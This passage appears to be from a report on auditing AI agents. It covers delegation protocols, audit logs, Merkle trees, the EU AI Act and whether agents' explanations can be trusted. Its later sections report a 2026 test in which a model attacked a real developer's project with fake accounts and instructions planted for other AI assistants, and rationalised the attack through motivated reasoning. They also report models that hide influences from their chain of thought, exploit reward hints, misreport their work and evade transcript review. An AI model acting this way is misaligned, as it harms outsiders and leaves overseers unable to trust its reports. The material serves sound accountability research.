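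The last proposal uses no central server. The owner of a decentralised identifier creates it from a public key and controls it with the matching private key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines such identifiers with signed credentials that tie an agent's actions to a person for a limited time. The scheme would treat spending over an assigned budget as an attack. It would also commit collateral in advance, which might compensate the supplier but would not help the auditor establish who authorised the action.

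Anyone with access to the registry of identifiers could check the signatures, even if they had never dealt with Mara's company. But a key does not show that its owner is Mara, so someone still has to vouch that the key is hers. Otsuka and colleagues add that these systems are less decentralised than the name suggests, because registries and revocation lists need an authority to coordinate them.

| Proposal | Who can verify the chain | Can an intermediary widen or erase authority? | What it discloses | Status |
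|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | Anyone who trusts the issuers, mainly for the first step | Not in the grant Mara signed; later steps need more rules | The user, the agent and its limits | Research proposal |
| Transaction tokens | Programs inside one trust domain | The rules forbid widening, but leave the method for preserving the chain undefined | The transaction details, to every program that handles it | IETF working-group draft |
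| Identity chaining | Each server checks the grant from the one before | The first server must check for widening, but either can remove names | Whatever the servers pass on | Approved standard awaiting publication in August 2026; products exist |
| Actor chain, declared | Anyone who trusts the server | A dishonest server could do both | All, some or only the latest of the agents | Individual draft |
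| Actor chain, verified | Anyone with the signed statements and the agents' public keys | Erasure is detectable; spending limits need separate checks | The same choices | Individual draft |
| Credentials with decentralised identifiers | Anyone who can use the registry and trusts those who vouch for the keys | Not in a signed credential; later steps depend on the scheme | The identifiers, and any claims the agent presents | Proposal for the full scheme; products issue credentials to agents |

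Identity chaining is the furthest along. The IETF approved it as a Proposed Standard, and the announcement lists implementations by Keycloak, Okta and Auth0. By August 2026, the working group had agreed on the transaction tokens draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues and planned to submit it for approval in December. The actor-chain draft has no such backing, although its authors work for companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase.

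### Does any working system settle the question?

Otsuka and colleagues write that after repeated delegation, the question of who authorised the final action and who bears responsibility for it "has no answer in any production system". These are two separate questions, and no protocol could settle who bears responsibility, because the state of the tokens does not determine who must pay or explain.

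The survey also makes a narrower claim about authorisation: no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth step of a chain. This seems right for chains that cross company boundaries. Identity chaining does not supply that proof, because it makes the list of earlier services optional and lets servers change the names. It is the most obvious candidate for a counterexample, since products already support it and the survey's table of standards omits it.

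The broader claim is too strong within a single company. If one authorisation server handles every exchange between Mara, buyer-7 and scout-2, it can record each one, and an auditor can use those records to reconstruct who authorised what. The auditor has to trust the server, but companies already trust their own servers for many other things. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 documents and did not test working systems, so they could have missed companies that do this well, though there may be few. They cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicated with each other.

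Mara's company could also avoid the hardest part of the problem by not delegating to the supplier's agent. Scout-2 could send an ordinary purchase order in the company's name, and seller-4 could send back an invoice instead of charging the account directly. The supplier would not need to know about buyer-7 or scout-2 to get paid, and every remaining step would go through a server the company controls. According to Otsuka and colleagues, similarly cautious guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore forbids agents to pass privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

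## What must be recorded so that an action can be explained afterwards?

Even if every order runs through servers that Mara's company controls, an auditor who arrives three months later can learn only what those servers stored. A log line such as `14:05 agent=buyer-7 for=mara order=£4,800` helps, but it omits the spending limit that applied at 14:05 and the instruction the agent was working on. The auditor also can't tell from the line alone whether an administrator added it the night before the audit.

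### What ordinary audit standards require

Security teams kept audit records long before AI agents existed, and many of them follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. One of its controls, AU-3, lists six things that an audit record must establish. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces the list, which Mara's company could satisfy for the third order as follows:

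| AU-3 requires | Entry for the third order |
|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | Purchase order |
| When it occurred | 14:05 on 1 December 2026 |
| Where it occurred | The purchasing system |
| Its source | The network address of the machine running buyer-7 |
| Its outcome | Accepted |
| The identity of anyone or anything associated with it | buyer-7 |

The guidance accepts an identifier for a program in the last row, so the record would comply even without Mara's name.

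Another control, AU-10 (non-repudiation), calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. Each organisation decides which actions to cover, and NIST's examples include signing a contract and approving a procurement request. The usual methods are digital signatures and message receipts, so the company could comply by having buyer-7 sign every order with its private key.

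Both controls work well for a human buyer. He normally decides on the orders he places, so an auditor who has his name can ask him about them. An older NIST rule for government contractors, quoted in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, required organisations to trace users' actions to those users "so they can be held accountable". With an agent, the signature on the order leads to software, and the person behind it made a different, earlier decision. The company could comply with AU-3 and AU-10 and still have no record of what Mara told the agent to do, what limits she had set by then, or which sub-agent suggested the supplier. NIST allows organisations to record these things, and the current version of the contractor rule tells them to add information "as needed", but someone has to work out before the agent starts what will be needed.

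### Four kinds of record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft last revised on 7 September, proposes a fuller set of records. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may have a good log of its own step, but the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

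The draft has four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what passed between people and agents, such as instructions, replies, approvals and refusals. They also cover conversations between agents.
- Action records describe what an agent did to another system, at the point where the action took effect.
- Delegation records state who passed authority to whom, for what, and with what restrictions.
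- Authorisation transition records describe each change in what an agent may do, including the first grant, later approvals, withdrawals and expiry.

Every record from the same piece of work carries the same trace identifier, which the agents and services pass along with their requests. Most records also carry a parent identifier, which points to the earlier record that led to this one. An auditor can collect the records from wherever they are and use the identifiers to put them together, so no central system has to monitor everything as it happens.

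Mara's three orders might produce the records below, all with the trace identifier "trace-51".

| Time | Record | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | int-1 (interaction) | None | Mara tells buyer-7 to keep the storeroom stocked within company policy |
| 09:01 | auth-1 (authorisation transition) | int-1 | Mara permits orders of up to £3,000 each |
| 10:35 | int-2 (interaction) | int-1 | buyer-7 asks to order paper for about £4,800, and Mara clicks "approve" |
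| 10:36 | auth-2 (authorisation transition) | int-2 | The limit rises to £5,000 per order |
| 10:38 | del-1 (delegation) | int-2 | buyer-7 lets scout-2 search for suppliers until 11:00 |
| 10:42 | act-1 (action) | int-2 | First order, £4,800 |
| 12:15 | act-2 (action) | int-1 | Second order, £4,800 |
| 14:05 | act-3 (action) | int-1 | Third order, £4,800 |
| 15:30 | auth-3 (authorisation transition) | int-1 | Mara lowers the limit to £2,000 per order |

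In the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz use for their examples, the record of the third order would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-3",
  "trace_id": "trace-51",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:05:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "buyer-7" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "mara" },
  "action": {
    "target": "purchasing-system", "operation": "place_order",
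    "amount": 4800, "currency": "GBP"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["mara", "buyer-7"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["place_orders"], "max_per_order": 5000 }
}
```

### What was the agent allowed to do at 14:05?

If the auditor looks up the agent's settings in March, she will find a limit of £2,000 and may conclude that all three orders broke it. To find the authority in force at the third order, she has to replay the changes:

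1. Before 09:01, buyer-7 may not order anything.
2. After auth-1, it may place orders of up to £3,000 each.
3. After auth-2, it may place orders of up to £5,000 each.
4. The next change, auth-3, came at 15:30, so it does not affect an order placed at 14:05.

The agent therefore had permission to spend £4,800 at 14:05.

The parent identifiers show that the first order came from int-2, in which Mara approved a purchase of paper, and that the other two came from the general instruction she gave at 09:00. So Mara approved one order, but auth-2 raised the limit for every order after it. The auditor can ask her whether she knew that, and can ask whoever designed the approval screen why it didn't show this. Mara can use int-1 to show that she mentioned company policy.

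This works only if the agent keeps the same trace identifier all day. If it started a new one for each order, the auditor would have to search for everything buyer-7 did for Mara, which is one of the searches Kühlewind and Birkholz want a future standard to support. An inaccurate clock could also make an authorised order look unauthorised. If the purchasing system's clock were ten minutes slow, the first order would appear at 10:32, before Mara had raised the limit. Under NIST's catalogue, each organisation decides how precise its timestamps must be. The parent identifier would help, because an order that points to int-2 must have come after it, even if the order's timestamp is earlier.

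### Why the agent should not keep its own records

Records that buyer-7 writes itself may be inaccurate, although this would be the simplest way to create them. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* misreported their work to their users, and an agent that does this may also misreport its work in a log. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted because the auditor is examining its behaviour. They write that an agent recording itself may produce useful data but "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party".

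NIST warns that human administrators who are under audit may switch off logging or alter the records, and recommends giving control of the logs to a smaller group. It also recommends storing the records on a physically separate system, so that an attacker who breaks into the audited machine does not get the logs too.

In the draft, a separate auditing service puts the records into a standard form and signs them with its own key. The tools and services that an agent uses also record each request as it reached them. If buyer-7 reported an order of £3,800 and the purchasing system received one of £4,800, the two records would conflict, and the auditor would know which order to investigate.

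The draft is not entirely consistent about how independent the recorder must be. One passage says that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but others let the program that hosts the agent do the recording, or let each agent's operator run its own record store. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that both alternatives place more trust in the operator. When the host program does the recording, they suggest registering the records with an outside service to guard against collusion.

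If Mara's employer runs both the agent and the recorder, keeping the two separate protects the auditor against a faulty agent but not against a finance director who wants to remove the third order from the log. To guard against that, somebody outside the company needs to hold evidence of what the log contained.

### Hash chains

The outsider can keep a hash of the log instead of a copy. A hash is a short code that a cryptographic hash function computes from a record of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

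To build a hash chain, the company combines each new record's hash with the result of the previous step. Write H for the hash function, and h1, h2 and h3 for the hashes of the three orders:

```
c1 = h1
c2 = H(c1, h2)
c3 = H(c2, h3)
```

If someone later changes the first order from £4,800 to £3,800, h1 changes, and so do c1, c2 and c3. An auditor who received c3 on the day of the orders can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

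To detect a change, she needs to have received c3 from a source the company can't alter. If the only copy is in the company's log, whoever alters the order can recalculate the whole chain and replace c3. If the last value she received was c2, the company could delete the third order without her noticing, because c2 does not depend on it. A chain therefore protects records only up to the last value that left the company's control.

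Long chains are also cumbersome to check. To confirm the first of 1,048,576 records against the latest value, the auditor needs the hashes of the other 1,048,575, which come to about 33.6 megabytes. An auditor can easily handle that once, but it is a burden for a supplier checking a single order on a phone, or a service answering thousands of such requests a day.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much smaller by combining hashes in pairs. Here is a tree for the three orders and Mara's later change to the limit:

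```
                    root = H(h12, h34)
                   /                  \
        h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
          /         \              /         \
        h1           h2          h3           h4
     order 1      order 2     order 3     new limit
```

An outside service signs the root and gives copies to anyone who may need to check the log. When the auditor wants to confirm that the third order is in the tree, she needs the record of that order, its position and two other hashes:

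1. The service sends her h4 and h12.
2. She calculates h3 from the record of the third order.
3. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
4. She combines h12 with h34 to get the root.
5. She compares her result with the signed root.

If they match, the order was in the tree when the service signed it. The two hashes she received are called an inclusion proof. They are derived from the other two orders and the new limit, which she didn't need to see.

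Each extra level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. Four records need two hashes and eight need three. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, so in a log of about a million records, a proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The signature and the record's position add a little more.

The auditor can also check that the service has only added to the log since her last visit. If two more records arrive, the service combines their hashes into h56, and the new root is H(root, h56). If she kept the old root, she needs only h56 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. This check is called a consistency proof, and in larger trees it takes only a few more hashes.

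A dishonest service could still keep two trees, one with the third order and one without, and show them to different people. Each tree would pass every check above. Kühlewind and Birkholz call an append-only register of this kind a transparency log, and say it cannot give auditors conflicting histories. In practice, that depends on the auditors comparing the roots they received. The draft advises organisations that fear a compromised service to register their records with several services and check that they agree.

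### Authentic records can still be false or incomplete

A receipt from a transparency log proves that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. It does not prove that the record's stated source is correct, since anyone with permission to register records could register an invented record.

The draft relies on signatures for that and, for stronger evidence, on remote attestation. A protected component in the machine, often a security chip, calculates hashes of the running software and signs them. A separate verifier compares them with the hashes of approved versions and reports whether they match. The auditor can then see which software was running, and with what settings, when the machine produced the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that if no such evidence is available, the record can include that fact.

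A record can be authentic and registered on time but still be wrong. Software that passes every attestation check can have a bug that makes it record the wrong amount. More importantly for the £14,400, the company may never have registered the third order. The first two would still have valid inclusion proofs, so the auditor would count £9,600 and find nothing wrong.

| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
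|---|---|---|
| Did this system produce the record? | A signature, supported by attestation | The software was approved but faulty |
| Did the record exist on 1 December, in this form? | A receipt and inclusion proof from a transparency log | The record was already false on 1 December |
| Are there records of all the orders? | Comparison with invoices, deliveries, payments and the supplier's own log | Every source omits the same order |

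Numbering the records helps a little. If the log goes from 57 to 59, someone has to explain what happened to record 58. But actions taken while the recorder is switched off get no numbers, so they leave no gap in the sequence.

The better approach is to compare records from parties that have different reasons to keep them. The supplier wants to be paid, so it will have invoices for all three orders, and the bank will have the payments. A total of £14,400 in the bank's records and £9,600 in the company's would expose the missing order. This works well for purchases, which other parties also record, but less well when an agent reads a confidential file, because the only other evidence may be in the system that held the file. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

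### What the EU AI Act requires companies to keep

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act are much less detailed than the draft. They take effect on the deferred timetable and apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not cover Mara's agent.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation. The Article lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

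Article 19 requires providers to keep whichever of these logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months is a short time to keep records that may be needed to explain an action. If the rules applied to Mara's agent and the company kept its logs for the minimum period, it could delete them in June 2027, before an annual audit at the end of the year. Tax and accounting rules would normally require the company to keep the invoices for much longer. The auditor could then prove that the company had spent £14,400 but might have no record of Mara's approval or the change to the limit.

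The words "under their control" leave another gap. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the deployer may hold only a summary of what the agent did, and Article 26 does not oblige the deployer to obtain the rest. None of the three Articles requires anyone to record a chain of delegation, use a Merkle tree or keep the recorder separate from the agent. A provider could comply with an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit, as long as it met the Act's general cybersecurity requirements.

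### What a full log reveals about people

Recording more can also expose private information, because interaction records contain what people told their agents, often in their own words, and people tell agents a lot. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that she asked an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs very little of this information to sell her a ticket.

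Logs also record how people supervise agents. If the records show that Mara approved the £4,800 request two seconds after it appeared, the auditor can reasonably doubt that she read it. Her manager could also use the same timestamps to monitor how quickly she works all day.

The trace identifier adds to the problem because it is meant to link records across companies, so anyone who sees it in several places can also link a person's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an outside company could learn roughly how large a piece of work was, how it was organised and who took part in it earlier. For example, a supplier might work out that scout-2 had already approached four of the supplier's competitors.

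Their main remedy is to register only a hash of a conversation with the transparency log and keep the text elsewhere, under stricter access rules. If Mara's company later produces the text of int-2, the auditor can hash it and check that the hash matches the one in the log. Nobody else needs to read the text. The company can also delete the text, which it couldn't do if the text were in the append-only log. After that, the auditor can still prove that the conversation existed, but not what anyone said in it.

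A plain hash does not always hide the data it was made from. There are only 500,000 possible amounts up to £5,000, counting in pence. Someone who knew the rest of a record could hash it with each amount until one matched, which would take an ordinary laptop about a second. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and giving that number only to people who are allowed to check the record. Even then, the entry shows that something happened at a particular time. If a company normally registers three conversations a day with its lawyers' agent and one day registers ninety, an observer could draw conclusions without seeing the text.

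Redaction is more flexible. If the recorder hashes each field with its own random number, the company can show the auditor the amount and supplier of an order while hiding the delivery address. But the hidden field may be the one that explains the decision. If a sub-agent drops a self-employed joiner from a list of suppliers because of his credit record, redacting that record protects his privacy but also hides the reason for the decision he wants to challenge.

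The draft includes further measures to limit linking. A company can encrypt trace identifiers so that only a named auditor can read them, use a different identifier with each service, or replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code when a request leaves the company. With the last option, the supplier would need the company's help to find out who took part.

No retention policy will satisfy every forum. For purchases, a sensible compromise would be to keep the action, delegation and authorisation records for as long as the invoices, since these records contain little personal information beyond names. Conversations are more sensitive, so the company could restrict access to them and delete them sooner. But it would have to make an exception as soon as anyone disputed an order, because int-2 is the only record of what Mara saw when she clicked "approve".

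### How far the IETF has got

Kühlewind and Birkholz present their draft as unfinished. The field names in their examples are placeholders, and the design still needs a full analysis of possible attacks. It supports investigation after the event but does not cover stopping an agent while it works. They also say that it does not solve the alignment of the model behind the agent, so an agent could still do something it should not, even if the company keeps excellent records.

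The IETF has been slow to take on this work. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a working group, with an expected attendance of about 100. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials to agents, was an early respondent who thought the proposed charter suited companies better than consumers. A person might send an agent to buy trainers from a dozen online shops, many of which do not use OAuth and recognise a customer only by a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser. These shops have nowhere to record a delegation chain and may not know there is one. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that would work without the shop's cooperation. He had a commercial interest in the answer, but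 the problem he described is real, and it affects consumers, who are the least able to investigate for themselves.

The session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. It allotted ten minutes to Kühlewind for the architecture, half an hour to open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and then ten minutes to questions to the room. The answers to such questions do not settle the matter. At a similar session on agent communication in July, the show of hands was not binding and participants still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

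It is not yet clear whether the November session will lead to a working group. Under the charter proposed in May, the group would define record formats and ways to pass trace identifiers between systems, but not auditing policies. Mara's company would still have to decide which of her agent's actions to record and how long to keep the records.

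## Can the agent's own explanation be relied on?

Suppose the auditor finds a message that buyer-7 wrote just before the third order: "Paper is below the minimum level and this supplier delivers fastest, so I am ordering more." With a reliable log, the auditor can confirm that the agent generated this message at 14:05. How well the message explains the order depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

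She may want the cause of the order, meaning anything that would have changed the result if it had been different. She may want the considerations, meaning the information that counted for or against the order when the model generated it. Or she may want a justification, meaning a reason for placing the order that a forum should accept. The considerations are only some of the causes. For example, if the software around the model shortened the agent's notes and dropped the line about competing quotes, that omission helped cause the order, but the model had no way to mention it.

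| What the account offers | How it might read for the split orders | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent ordered a third time because its notes left out the running total | With the total added, the agent usually stops after two orders |
| Considerations that moved the model | Low stock and fast delivery counted in favour, and nothing counted against | A change in the stock level or delivery time changes what the agent does |
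| Justification | The office would have run out of paper before anyone could get competing quotes | Stock records, the time that quotes usually take, and a person's judgement that the policy allows an exception |

An agent's explanation can correctly identify what caused an action without justifying it, or offer a good justification that wasn't the cause. A hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue might have led the model to split the purchase, and an accurate report of that would not justify the split. Or the shortage may have been real and urgent, but the agent would have reordered without it. The auditor could then accept these three orders and still have reason to worry about the next one.

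### Does written reasoning reveal what influenced an answer?

Many of the models behind agents generate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what influenced the output. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, because an unfaithful chain of thought may also make sense.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' explanations another way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.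 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving the hint out to save space.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

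Those models are now old, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas an agent that works for hours relies more on its text to carry plans and results from one step to the next. The 2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often buyer-7 leaves something out. But a newer model's answers can still omit something that may have influenced them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

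### The attack on a real software project

The most thorough attempt so far to find out why an agent acted as it did concerns a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

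In the worst run, the model had not found a way into the network. It searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach its users. It submitted a malicious change to the project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

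UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, and the institute's *Incident Report* made the incident public a week later. The model's own text contained an excuse, describing the people the model was targeting as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them.

The excuse matters because a human tester who attacks a stranger's computer has made an understandable mistake if he was wrongly told it was part of the exercise, but is much harder to excuse if he told himself that because he wanted to finish it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic examined the worst run in depth and then the other eight. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and AISI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate review.

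### Changing the facts and running it again

AISI's investigators did more than ask Mythos 5 why it had attacked. If it attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it stop. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested this prediction.

1. They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious change, and produced the summary that the software makes when an agent's history becomes too long. An agent continues from such a summary as if it were its own notes.
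2. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. One said that the account was much older than the exercise, and another that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.
4. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so the replays could not harm anyone.
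5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

The investigators ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. The edits did not reduce the attacks. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued in every replay, either by attacking the maintainer or by preparing to. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, the model continued in three of 25 replays.

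Järviniemi and colleagues find those three replays concerning, but note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or operator, not the agent's notes. The other 22 show that an explicit prohibition changed what the model did most of the time, while facts about the victim had not. Nobody could have learned this from the model's statement that the maintainer was a persona.

Mara's company could use the same method on the third order. It would restore buyer-7's notes as they stood at 14:04, connect the agent to a simulated purchasing system, and run it 25 times with the notes unchanged and 25 times with the running total of £9,600 added. If the agent ordered again in 24 of the unchanged runs but only 3 of the others, the missing total would be a likely cause of the third order. One run of each kind would not be enough, since results vary from run to run. The company would also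 need the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn by the time the auditor arrives in March.

A replay shows how a model tends to behave in a reconstructed situation, which may differ from what it did in the original incident. Replays also work badly if the model detects that the situation is reconstructed. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In a broader set of simulated tests, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included reasoning that the results it received were fabricated.

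### When the answers and the conduct diverge

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It said this more often as the edits increased, but in the replays, when it resumed the task from the same notes, it attacked as before. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this gap between answers and actions. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, although its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment.

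The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In the replays with all 16 edits, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. New evidence does not explain this increase. Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those 25 replays and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, in favour of one in one, and neither way in six.

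A model's answer to a question about its action is a new output, generated in different conditions from the action, so it should not be treated as the admission of a witness who knew the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training. If Mara asks buyer-7 in March whether splitting an order to avoid the quotes policy is acceptable, it may correctly say no, but she would learn little from that answer about why it placed the third order or whether it would place another one tomorrow.

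A model's later answers can differ from its reasoning even when the written reasoning left nothing out. In the broader tests, Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned that the task might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the investigators asked afterwards what the task was for, its answers described it as one in 45% of runs. Some of that difference may reflect an influence the model had not written down, but the question itself may also have prompted the idea.

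### Reasons that all pointed the same way

The investigators also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's most common one, used in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the test's designers, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 21% of answers it pointed out that the project fitted the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12% it argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment to be artificial, although it was 2026. Its chain of thought in the replays contained similar leaps. In one replay, the model noted that it was on public GitHub and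 that another user in the discussion was real, but called the scene "presumably staged".

Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. The investigators conclude that it probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task influenced how it assessed the evidence. Their evidence that training caused this is indirect. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty.

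Such reasoning can also defeat an automated review. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, a program that checked transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A company that uses one model to review another's explanations could have the same problem.

A sponsor may not see the agent's original reasoning, because some services instead show a summary written by a separate model. When AISI ran its replays with summaries, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue. The investigators think the summarizing model produced these refusals. A reader of such a summary could conclude that the agent had refused a task it was still working on.

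Even so, the investigators call the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident. It shows what the model had noticed and which plans it had considered, and it can show why an agent stopped. In the broader tests, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to create a GitHub account. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. A model that stops because of a practical obstacle may go ahead once that obstacle is gone.

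### Reports of success

An agent's account may also be wrong about what it achieved, though this is usually easier to check than why it acted. If buyer-7 reports that all the month's purchases complied with company policy, Mara can compare the report with the invoices and the policy. A claim that the agent had "compared the market thoroughly" would be harder to check, unless the log shows which suppliers it contacted and what they offered.

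### Does an explanation move blame to the machine?

A convincing explanation could also make the software look like the party that should answer for the action. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that this can happen with systems that explain their decisions after making them. They adopt the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons on which someone acted, so a system that produces reasons will look like something people can blame. The reasons also make its behaviour seem intentional and its abilities seem greater, and both impressions tend to increase blame. Developers could exploit this by emphasising the system's role and keeping quiet about their own.

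The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central step is thin. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one where people blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions. These studies show that people will blame software whether or not it explains itself. The paper does not report an experiment testing whether people blame a system's developers less when the same system explains itself. People might also blame the system more without blaming anyone else less.

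The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether the agent gives one. If buyer-7 says only "I am ordering more", the auditor may think of it as a careless colleague. An explanation that mentions the check on single orders leads her to the person who configured that check. AISI likewise looked beyond the model in its investigation. After examining the model's reasons at length, it raised the possibility that training had favoured such reasoning, and it stressed that evaluators must build test environments from which a model cannot attack outsiders, whatever it tries to do.

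Lima and colleagues also worry about the people affected by a system's decisions. If Mara's company told the self-employed joiner that a better credit record would have kept him on its list of suppliers, he might find that useful. But it would also suggest that the outcome was in his hands, even though the company chose to use credit records to select joiners. Lima and colleagues recommend systems whose workings people can follow directly, which is hardly an option with today's language models. Their advice that an explanation should not play up the system's role as an agent is easier to follow. Mara could write that the company's agent placed three orders under a limit she had set, and that the check did not add them together.

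### What a sponsor can use

If Mara is buyer-7's sponsor, she can use its explanation as a source of leads. The message about low stock gives her a reason to check the stock records, and the chain of thought may show that the agent read the quotes policy and then ignored it. Such an admission deserves more weight than a statement that everything was in order. Mythos 5's invalid reasons all favoured carrying on with the task, so a sponsor should be most suspicious of reasons that justify what the agent did.

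She should check the agent's actions against invoices and deliveries, and its authority against the record of permissions. In AISI's broader tests, some models treated a user's generic message to continue as authorisation for an attack, so a statement by buyer-7 that Mara had approved the third order would not show that she had. To establish the cause, she needs replays or other evidence independent of the agent's own description.

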